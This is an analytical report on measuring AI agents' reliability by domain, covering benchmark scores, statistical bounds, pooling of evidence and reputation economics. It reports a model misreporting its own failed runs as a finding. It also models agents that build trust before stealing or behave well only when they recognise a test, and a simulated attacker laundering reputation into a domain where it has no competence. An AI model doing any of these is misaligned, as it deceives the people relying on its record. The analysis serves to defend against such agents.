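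The post treats Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although that training might also improve other skills. A cleaner test would check whether a skill that models never practised in training follows the general factor, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

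Newer models show a similar split. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that chose a programming agent by overall score would have picked the weaker programmer. The overall gap was small, though, and the scores change as Epoch AI updates the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166.

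### Why a high correlation is not a low failure rate

Suppose six models, listed from oldest to newest, have these success rates:

| Model | Letters | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 74% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 6 | 99% | 66% |

The rank correlation between letters and payments is 0.77, about as high as Epoch AI found between benchmarks of the same category. Yet model 6, the best at letters, gets 34 per cent of payments wrong. The correlation depends only on how the models rank against one another, not on how well each performs, so it would still be 0.77 if every figure in the payments column were halved. Agent A's scores of 99 per cent on summaries and 60 per cent on payments would therefore not be unusual even if the two skills were highly correlated.

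A second problem for a buyer is that most of the correlation in the table comes from models 1 to 3, which no company would consider. Among models 4 to 6, the order for payments is the reverse of the order for letters, a correlation of −1.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

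Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a comparison of five recent models' scores on a public benchmark of professional work and on its own extended version, which covers 44 occupations. Claude Fable 5 came last on the public version with 78.6 per cent and first on the extended one with 65.3 per cent. The rank correlation between the two versions works out at −0.2. Five models from one vendor's page can't establish much, but both versions test the same kind of work, so one would expect the rankings to agree more closely.

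Models with similar overall scores can also differ widely in particular domains. Epoch AI's results page for OpenAI's model, *GPT-5.2*, lists its index score as 155, while a model that Anthropic released 17 days earlier has 152. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, GPT-5.2 scored 32 per cent and the Anthropic model scored 5 per cent. On chess puzzles, they scored 48 and 14 per cent.

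The same is true of the highest-scoring models. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm whose leaderboard Zhu used, launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, but six different models led at least one benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall, scored highest on tasks in a computer terminal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 8 points behind Opus 5.5, was best at automating workflows in business software, which is probably the closest of the nine to running an accounts department.

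An average can hide a gap even within a single test. In one exam in the index, half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78 per cent on reasoning, but on knowledge they scored 58 and 50 per cent respectively. Their totals, 68 and 64 per cent, don't show that the whole difference comes from knowledge.

Success rates can hide inconsistency too. A model that solves 80 per cent of tasks might always solve the same 80 per cent, or it might have an 80 per cent chance on each attempt at every task. In the first case, a company can learn which tasks not to give it. In the second, the model could fail on any task, and it would get a given task right three times in a row only 51 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, with three attempts at each. Models that solved similar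 numbers of tasks at least once differed in how reliably they solved them. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks.

### The index and real work

Benchmarks are a substitute for real work, so it is worth checking whether a single benchmark score predicts how well models do actual jobs. Epoch AI tried this with its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues.

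In that round, published in October, the index predicted the result well. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same index score, and each met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average.

In November the index was a worse guide. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newer versions of both models, which were then roughly tied at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. These averages come from a small set of tasks at one organisation, so the gap might be smaller elsewhere. But a company with similar work that looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2.

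An average of 65 per cent also doesn't mean a model can do 65 per cent of the work. None of the six models in the November round met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. Hong and colleagues explain that a model may collect points on the easy criteria and fail the ones that matter. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Someone who had to check for mistakes like that would save much less than 65 per cent of the effort.

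The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 was good enough at making basic charts that Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. But when asked to design a graphic in the house style, the same model included too much information, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

A model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder to a person, which people call *jagged* competence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still falls well behind in important parts of many tasks. He thinks the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They would also be harder for a buyer to find with a few quick trials.

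*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 practical tasks from eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 per cent, the reverse of their order in Epoch AI's test. Both results can be right, because the two tests cover different mixes of tasks. Although Astra came first overall, Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

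GDPx also shows that a low score in a domain doesn't always mean a model is incompetent there. Safety filters stop some models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and the main ranking counts these refusals as failures. Kan and colleagues think Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked first in biology probably because its rivals refused more often. The refusals matter to a company that wants help with biology, but a company that uses the biology score to judge general ability will underrate the models that refused.

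Even the leading model fails most ordinary freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of real projects to an acceptable standard, compared with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's rate was nearly twice that of Opus 4.8, though it had scored lower than Opus 4.8 on the public benchmark in Mercor's comparison. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

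### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent that doesn't know a supplier's account number can say so or make one up. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as failures, but if the agent says it doesn't know, the company only has to make a phone call, while if it makes up a number, the company may lose the payment.

Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is a guessing rate:

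guessing rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

Suppose two agents each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. One has a guessing rate of 59 per cent and gives 295 wrong answers, while the other has a guessing rate of 4 per cent and gives 20. The first gives nearly fifteen times as many wrong answers despite having the same accuracy.

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a guessing rate on AA-Omniscience of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October it had reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings were not all the same, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. Opus 5.5 was 8 points ahead of Argon on the Intelligence Index, yet its guessing rate was about twelve times as high. It also had the best overall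 result on AA-Omniscience, because that result rewards correct answers as well as penalising wrong ones.

The test is harder than most office work because models must answer from memory, without any tools. A payments agent could look up an account number in the supplier file, so the rates don't forecast how often it would invent one. They are most relevant when the file has no entry and the agent has to decide whether to stop and ask.

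The guessing rate has little influence on the overall score. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, the rate makes up 5 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and accuracy on the same questions makes up another 10 per cent. A model that cut its guessing rate from 59 to 4 per cent, with no other change, would gain only 2.75 points.

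## Estimating reliability domain by domain from few records

A company can avoid the problems of an overall score by keeping a separate score for each domain. Each score then needs its own evidence, and a record of two thousand jobs may contain only twenty in the domain that matters.

### How many trials a separate score needs

Suppose an agent has made n payments without an error. If its true failure rate is p, and the payments are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

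(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is p ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when some were claiming that nobody had died in their series of operations, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. The 3 applies to a confidence level of 95 per cent. It becomes 2.3 for 90 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent.

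With 20 clean payments, the exact bound is 14 per cent, so the agent might still be getting one payment in seven wrong. Showing that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 clean payments. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects not yet seen, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, applies the rule separately to each age and gender group. At 300 trials per domain, a company that wants a bound of 1 per cent in each of twenty domains needs about 6,000 clean trials. If it wants 95 per cent confidence that all twenty bounds hold at once, it needs about 600 per domain, or 12,000 in total.

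Those figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes during the test. An agent that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the rate the company allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 payments without an error. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing controllers that learned by trial and error, gives the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence: 45 if none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

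For a record that includes failures, the exact bound comes from the binomial distribution. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose results vary from run to run, uses it to prove that an agent below the required pass rate will rarely pass. The one-sided lower bound is the success rate L at which a record this good or better would have only a 5 per cent chance. Agent B, from the earlier comparison, got 19 of 20 payments right, so

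L²⁰ + 20L¹⁹(1 − L) = 0.05

which gives L ≈ 78 per cent. Agent A got 12 of 20 right, and its upper bound is also about 78 per cent. Twenty payments each are just about enough to show that B is better than A, but they can't show that B is good enough to work unsupervised.

Published results for individual domains often rest on few records. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate for each of 26 apps. The rates run from 12 to 65 per cent, but each is based on only 7 to 44 tasks. In the banking app, the agent passed 13 of 22 tasks (59 per cent), with a 95 per cent interval of about 36 to 79 per cent. Most of the other apps' rates fall inside that interval.

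The bounds also assume that the trials are a fair sample of the work. People often review a job because somebody complained about it, which makes the agent look worse than it is. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this by sampling from a set of user-rated conversations, picking rejected responses about twice as often as the rest. Larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value without removing the bias, so the supposed 95 per cent intervals contained the true value far less than 95 per cent of the time.

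A test set can be misleading in a similar way. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions. Likewise, the company would learn a lot about one supplier's invoices from 300 near-identical examples, but much less about payments in general.

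Better statistics can make some trials unnecessary. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats each task as having its own success probability and estimates how those probabilities vary across the whole set. Its estimates from five attempts per task were close to the results from eighty. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that stops testing a task once the estimate is precise enough, which leaves more trials for tasks with erratic results. Neither method can supply evidence about a type of payment that a company's tests leave out.

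### Borrowing evidence from other domains

*Pooling* means using an agent's record in one domain to estimate its reliability in another. *AgentReputation* rules this out, so the system ignores an agent's debugging record when choosing an agent for a security audit. That seems too strict, given how strongly models' results on different benchmarks correlate. Employers of human freelancers have a similar problem when a good translator applies for an editing job. *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets* (Kokkodis and Ipeirotis, 2016) studies how reputation carries over between types of work on sites such as oDesk and TaskRabbit.

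A standard method of pooling is *shrinkage*, which moves a noisy estimate towards the value that other evidence would lead one to expect:

estimate = γ × direct result + (1 − γ) × expected result

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the direct result due to chance, which falls as the record grows, and σ² is the variance of true success rates around their expected values. If direct results are noisy and true rates are usually close to their expected values, γ is small and the estimate stays near the expected result.

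A's 60 per cent on twenty payments gives a d of 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012. If other evidence suggests 95 per cent, and true rates typically differ from expectation by 10 percentage points, then σ² is 0.01, γ is 0.45 and the estimate is 79 per cent. If true rates typically differ by only 5 points, the estimate rises to 89 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which the company has to estimate from how much agents' results vary between domains. If the 60 per cent came from two thousand payments, the estimate would stay close to it under either assumption.

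Kawano and colleagues tested shrinkage on a public leaderboard with 9,324 questions of 34 types. They took a random tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and estimated how well Microsoft's phi-4 model would do on all the questions of each type. Estimates from each type's own sample had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking all 34 estimates towards a common average barely reduced it.

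Information about the types themselves did help. When Kawano and colleagues added the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and let the estimate for each type draw more on related types, the error fell to 5.9 points. Without these changes, reaching the same accuracy would have taken nearly twice as many questions. So for estimating how reliably an agent handles payments, other agents' results on payments may be more useful than the agent's own average on other work.

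They also applied the method to conversations with 21 models, using an AI judge's scores and facts such as response length. In the quarter of domains with the least precise direct estimates, the intervals shrank from 15 to 7 points on a 100-point satisfaction scale. Here too, every domain had some data for the direct estimates. They consider it an open question whether such a model can give reliable estimates for a domain with no results.

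### From separate scores to a global one

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, put separate scores, global scores and everything between them into one formula. Their estimate of agent i's competence at skill k is

estimateᵢₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all skills j, nᵢⱼ is the number of times the agent has tried skill j, and oᵢⱼ is its average score there. The coupling Wₖⱼ is the weight that one trial of skill j has in the estimate for skill k. A skill's coupling with itself is 1.

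If every other coupling is 0, the formula gives separate scores. If they are all 1, it gives one global score. With A and B's records from the earlier comparison, the estimates for payments are:

| Coupling between skills | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate scores) | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.2 | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 1 (global score) | 97.9% | 95.0% |

At a coupling of 0.1, the estimate for A is far too high, but B still ranks first and gets the payments. Above about 0.19, A ranks first. This happens because A's record is so long. At a coupling of 0.1, its 980 other jobs count as 98 payments, against only 20 real ones. In the shrinkage example with σ at 10 points, the expected result had the weight of 24 payments, however many summaries it was based on. Xia and Wang's formula has no such limit, so a long enough record of easy work can outweigh the direct evidence.

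To compare scoring methods, Xia and Wang measure *routing regret*, which is the competence lost by sending tasks to the wrong agents:

regret = average over skills of (best agent's competence − chosen agent's competence)

Suppose A's and B's success rates equal their true competence. Sending everything to A loses 35 points on payments and nothing on summaries or calendar tasks, for an average of 11.7 points across the three skills. Sending everything to B loses only 4 points on summaries, for an average of 1.3. Regret weights every skill equally, so payments count for a third of it even though they make up 2 per cent of the agents' records.

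Xia and Wang then simulated twelve agents with four skills, in two groups of related skills. Partial pooling did best when agents differed widely, evidence was sparse and the skills were correlated. When agents differed widely and had only one trial per skill, regret was 0.107 with partial pooling and 0.176 with separate scores. As trials accumulated, separate scores caught up. When the agents were similar, a global score was good enough.

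Correlation matters because an agent's record in an unrelated skill only adds noise to the estimate. When skills were uncorrelated, a fixed coupling did slightly worse than the best alternative, by 0.018. Xia and Wang therefore also tried an *adaptive* coupling, which estimates the correlation between skills from all the agents' results and uses an agent's record in one skill to estimate another only where that correlation is positive. In the simulations, the adaptive coupling never did worse than the alternatives.

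### The test on AppWorld

For real data, Xia and Wang used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands in simulated apps and a program checks the results. They downloaded published results for 14 agents on the same 168 tasks and labelled each task with its main app, one of seven. The agents combined four models with different *scaffolds*, the software around a model that organises its planning and tool use.

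| How the tasks were shared out | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent for everything | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| Best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| Best agent for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Choosing an agent for each app raised the average score by about 4 points. An agent running GPT-4 Turbo was best at phone tasks, while two GPT-4o agents with different scaffolds were best at payments and music. The score from picking the best agent for each task is only an upper limit, because nobody could know the winners beforehand and, with fourteen agents trying each task, some of the successes will be luck.

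On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain from choosing by app almost vanished. It was larger when Xia and Wang divided the original tasks by difficulty:

| Tasks | Trials per agent and app | Correlation between apps | Gain from choosing by app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
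| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang attribute the pattern to correlation, since a specialist offers less when the same agents do well on every app. Sample size could also explain it. They picked and scored each app's best agent on the same results, so an agent that won by luck kept its lucky score. With 24 tasks, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of several similar agents will look better than it is. This effect is strongest where trials are fewest, which fits the larger gains in the three small groups. A company running this check on its own logs can avoid this bias by choosing the agents on one half of the tasks and scoring them on the other.

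All four models also date from 2024 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, a compilation of leaderboard results, lists pass rates of 18 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 27 per cent for GPT-4o's May 2024 version, but 73 per cent for the newer and fairly small Qwen3-14B. Xia and Wang expect the gain from separate scores to grow as marketplaces fill with more specialised agents. It could also shrink if general-purpose agents become good at every app, and results from 2024 can't show which will happen.

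### Reputation laundering

Pooling lets an agent's good record in one domain count in others where it has no record, and people can exploit this. *Reputation laundering* is using a good record in an easy domain to win trust in another. It doesn't require false claims, because, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out, an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

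Xia and Wang added an attacker to the AppWorld agents, with a perfect record in the note-taking app but no record or competence in the phone app. Among the honest agents, results in the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, which seemed to justify pooling. But at a coupling of 0.1, the attacker took over the phone tasks, and routing regret rose from 0 to 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

One note-taking task would have been enough. Let B be the number of tasks the attacker has done in the easy skill, o its average score there and β the coupling. It has done nothing in the target skill, so the easy skill supplies the only term in the formula:

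estimate = (β × B × o) / (β × B) = o

Both β and B cancel. The coupling sets how much borrowed evidence counts relative to direct evidence, but the attacker has no direct evidence, so the estimate depends entirely on borrowed evidence. An agent with one perfect summary and no payments would get an estimate of 100 per cent for payments and rank above agent B, which has made twenty. Reducing the coupling or limiting how many easy tasks can count makes no difference, unless the limit is zero.

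The cancellation happens only because the formula has no starting value for an agent without a record. Adding Jøsang and Ismail's imaginary success and failure would prevent it. At a coupling of 0.1, the agent with one summary would then get an estimate of 52 per cent for payments, and it would need about 154 perfect summaries to overtake B. The attack would cost more, but would still be affordable if summaries cost a few pence each.

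Checking that the record is genuine doesn't help either, because the attacker really did the note-taking. The attack also succeeded when the attacker split the work among several identities or started again under a new one. It can also distort the test of whether separate scores are worthwhile. For this pair of apps, choosing by skill was worth 0.19 among the honest agents. Including the attacker's perfect notes in the global comparison changed that figure to −0.06, which would suggest that the company should go back to a single score.

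*TrustFlow* also lists reputation laundering as a threat. Its separation by topic would stop a record in travel booking from counting towards medical advice, but it would help less in Xia and Wang's case, where the easy skill and the target skill are related.

### Requiring direct evidence

The defence that worked was a rule that an agent with no direct evidence in a skill can't borrow any from other skills. It reduced the attacker's regret from 0.94 to 0, and the honest agents kept the full benefit of separate scores.

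Three other defences failed at the same coupling. Adaptive coupling borrowed freely because the two skills were correlated among honest agents. A cap on borrowed evidence failed because of the same cancellation as before. A detector flagged agents with perfect records on easy tasks but no evidence from the target domain. It identified every attacker without a false alarm, but the attackers kept getting phone tasks because nothing acted on the warnings.

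The direct-evidence rule has its own weakness, which is that a failure counts as direct evidence. An attacker can try one phone task, fail it and then borrow again. With m failures in the target skill and B perfect results in the easy one, its estimate is

βB / (βB + m)

At a coupling of 0.1, one failure and 64 easy successes give 6.4 / 7.4, or 86 per cent, which was enough for the agent to take over the phone tasks again. Xia and Wang found no takeover with two or more failures, but they tested no more than 64 easy tasks. The formula gives the same 86 per cent for two failures with 128 easy successes and for four failures with 256. Xia and Wang call this cost steep, which is true only if the easy tasks are expensive.

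An attacker could get past the rule more easily with a single success. If it completed one easy phone task, or got lucky once, its record would be perfect in both skills and its estimate would be 100 per cent. Xia and Wang's attacker can't do this because they gave it no competence at phone tasks. But a real agent that fails at 40 per cent of payments would still have a 60 per cent chance of getting its first one right.

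This is a reason to require more than one direct trial, and the bounds on failure rates show how many more. A company could use pooled estimates to choose which agents get supervised trial payments, then use only the record of those payments to decide which agents may work alone. Honest newcomers could then build a record, whereas a strict direct-evidence rule would shut them out if nobody will assign a first payment to an agent without one.

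Xia and Wang's results apply only to work that a program can check, such as code, payments and data tasks. For a translation or a summary, the evidence is usually a customer's rating. More trials reduce the noise in these ratings but don't correct for dishonest raters, so the company has to judge the raters too, as EigenTrust tries to do.

The rule also depends on where the company draws the boundaries of a domain. Xia and Wang count every task in an app as the same skill, whatever its difficulty. If "payments" covers everything from a £5 refund to a £20,000 transfer, an agent can meet the direct-evidence rule for transfers by completing 300 clean refunds. A narrower domain, such as payments above £10,000, would prevent this but need its own 300 trials. An agent that behaves well only until the stakes rise would also do the most damage with payments of that size.

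## Why a good record does not reveal intent

Suppose two agents apply for the payments job. One is loyal and always pays what the company owes. The other is selfish and sometimes diverts money to an account it chooses, but only when the sum is large. Both handle small invoices the same way, so no number of small invoices will show the company which agent it has hired.

### Two kinds of agent with the same record

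Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a record should change the company's opinion:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this record from a selfish agent / chance of it from a loyal agent)

Suppose one agent in a hundred is selfish. If we ignore honest mistakes, selfish and unselfish agents are both certain to complete 10,000 small tasks cleanly. A clean record is therefore equally likely from either kind, and the probability that the agent is selfish is still 1 per cent.

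Large payments are more informative. If a selfish agent steals in one high-stakes case in ten, its chance of getting through 20 such cases without stealing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A loyal agent is certain to get through them. After 20 clean high-stakes cases, the probability that the agent is selfish is

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.12%

The expected loss from theft on the next £20,000 transfer falls from £20 to about £2.50. A more cautious thief takes longer to rule out. If the selfish agent steals in only one high-stakes case in a hundred, 20 clean cases lower the probability that the agent is selfish only to 0.82 per cent, and it takes about 210 to reach 0.12 per cent.

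All this assumes that the agent can't tell a test from the real thing. If it can, it will behave well whenever it recognises a test (a difficulty that also affects tests of AI models' conduct). For the agent that steals one time in ten, the results of 20 clean tests are then:

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Chance that a selfish agent passes all 20 | Probability that an agent that passed is selfish |
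|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.12% |
| Half | 36% | 0.36% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.82% |
| All | 100% | 1% |

The starting figure of 1 per cent is also an assumption. If it were 10 per cent, 20 clean high-stakes cases would bring it down to 1.3 per cent, still higher than the first calculation's starting figure. A company can't get the right figure from its own files, because selfish agents that haven't stolen yet look loyal in them.

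A spotless record can even be slight evidence of selfishness. Suppose loyal agents make honest mistakes in 1 per cent of small tasks, while selfish agents take enough care to make none. Then 100 perfect tasks raise the probability that an agent is selfish from 1 to 2.7 per cent. Few agents are likely to be that careful, but the example shows that what a record implies about intent depends heavily on whether loyal and selfish agents behave alike.

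The rule of three has the same weakness. It assumes that future jobs resemble the trial jobs, which is reasonable for accidental errors such as misread digits, but not when a selfish agent chooses which jobs to fail.

### Building credit and spending it

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, using models where each player has a hidden "type", meaning motives that the other players can't see. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can demonstrate reliability only through actions, such as supplying accurate and valuable information. A friend does this because they both want the same thing, but an enemy may do it too, to make a later lie more believable. Sobel describes when an enemy benefits from "cashing in" on the reputation.

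Until then, the enemy's information is accurate and useful. Sobel's theory helps to explain why people can work together for years without a binding contract, but usefulness is not evidence of friendship. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in such models early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys the trust. They study a different form of concealment, in which a spy appears ignorant by not acting on secret information for a while, and the target then acts more openly.

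Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out exactly when a player will imitate a different type. Their example is a chain store that faces a new rival in each of its markets, one after another. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs in each market are:

| | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
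| Rival enters, store starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

Reinhard Selten had shown that, if everyone knows the payoffs, the store can't scare off later rivals by fighting the first few. In the last market there is nobody left to scare, so the store shares it. The second-last rival knows this, so it knows the store would gain nothing by fighting, and it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

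Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store is "tough", meaning that it prefers price wars. With n markets left, a rival stays out if it thinks the probability of toughness is above 0.5ⁿ. This threshold is 6.25 per cent with four markets left and 12.5 per cent with three. If the rivals initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the store is tough, the first 97 rivals in a chain of 100 markets therefore stay out.

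Those rivals learn nothing about the store's type. If one of the first 96 entered by mistake, an ordinary store would fight just as a tough one would, and the probability of toughness would remain at 10 per cent. The 98th rival does enter. An ordinary store then fights with a probability of one third, so a fight raises the estimate to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 25%

If the store shares the market instead of fighting, every later rival knows that it is not tough. So the store's conduct starts to reveal whether it is tough only when it has little future business left to protect.

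The same reasoning applies to loyalty. Suppose a company has 100 equally valuable jobs for an agent, is 99 per cent sure that the agent is loyal, and will hand over each job as long as it is at least 90 per cent sure that the agent would do it honestly. A selfish agent does best by working honestly on the first 99 jobs and stealing on the last. A loyal agent would have the same record after 99 jobs, so the company's estimate stays at 99 per cent and it hands over the last job.

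Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results with a firm that always loses money by fighting. Its rivals think it might follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Even if they consider this very unlikely, the prospect of a fight can keep them out, while the chance that anyone ever sees a fight approaches zero. A reputation can therefore be effective even if hardly anyone has tested it.

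Neither model shows how common hidden motives are. Kreps and Wilson admit that small changes in the initial doubts greatly affect the outcome, and that game theory can't determine which doubts to assume. They suspect that a clever choice of doubts could produce almost any result.

### When reputation keeps a selfish agent honest

A selfish agent has no reason to steal if it would lose more in future work than it gained. If one theft ends all future work, honesty pays as long as

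g ≤ ρv / (1 − ρ)

where g is the gain from stealing, v is the profit from each future job, and ρ is the present value of £1 earned on the next job, allowing for the chance that there won't be one. With a profit of £50 a job and a ρ of 0.99, future work is worth £4,950. Such an agent would handle £500 invoices honestly for years and steal the first £20,000 it could. To make it honest with £20,000, the company would have to raise its profit to about £202 a job, or else limit how much it can pay out.

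This is why Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often and cares more about the future. It also means the incentive weakens once a reputation is damaged. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) studied the histories of eBay sellers and found that a first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 7 per cent into a weekly decline of 7 per cent. (The published version, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), gives 5 and 8 per cent.) Sellers with at least two bad ratings averaged 241 sales before the first and 189 more before the second.

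Cabral and Hortaçsu conclude that sellers made less effort once they had lost a perfect record. They also tested several versions of another explanation, that buyers became more critical once somebody else had complained, and found no support for them. For example, the buyers who left the first complaint were no harsher in general than those who left later ones.

The threat of lost work also depends on the agent keeping the same identity. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a community whose players are paired at random in each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1. When players can't change their names, the others can punish anyone who defected in the previous round. Compared with cooperating, a defector then gains 1 point at first and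 loses 2 in the next round, so a player with at least an even chance of staying for that round does at least as well by cooperating.

If players can change names freely, one who defects can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. The usual answer is to treat all newcomers badly for a while, which discourages name changes but also penalises honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do much better in a large community with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes. They suggest entry fees, and certificates that limit each person to one identifier per community for life. An operator who can register a new AI agent in a minute is in the same position as a player who can change names freely.

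Finally, other people have to find out about the theft. *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012), a study of an online drug market, collected 184,804 ratings, and 97.8 per cent of them were 4 or 5 out of 5. But established sellers often asked buyers to release the payment and leave a rating before the goods arrived. Buyers could also deal with a seller outside the market's payment system, which left no rating at all, and most frauds probably happened there, according to the study. On eBay, buyers had a reason not to report a bad sale. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that a buyer who left a negative rating had a 40 per cent chance of getting one back.

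Ratings can still be very valuable. Janetos and Tilly (2017), in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, collected 572,266 reviews from the Agora market, where cheated buyers had little legal recourse. Among established sellers, those with high ratings charged 20 per cent more than those with low ratings, and low-rated sellers were more likely to leave. Janetos and Tilly estimate that the market would have collapsed without ratings. In their model, however, each seller's quality is fixed, and sellers decide only when to leave. Their result is therefore good evidence that ratings drive out poor sellers, but it isn't a test of whether ratings can identify a good seller who plans to cheat later.

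### A market that closed with its customers' money

Incognito Market, another online drug market, operated from October 2020 to March 2024. According to *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*, a 2026 statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, it handled more than 640,000 transactions worth over $105 million. Customers kept cryptocurrency in accounts that the market controlled. After each sale, the market passed the buyer's money to the seller and kept 5 per cent. When its owner, Rui-Siang Lin, closed the market, he stole at least $1 million of the deposits and threatened to publish users' histories unless they paid him.

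If every one of those transactions had gone through properly, the failure rate would have been below about 1 in 213,000 by the rule of three. This might be a fair estimate of the risk of a software fault, but it had no bearing on whether Lin would keep the deposits. The average sale was worth about $164, and the final theft was about six thousand times larger.

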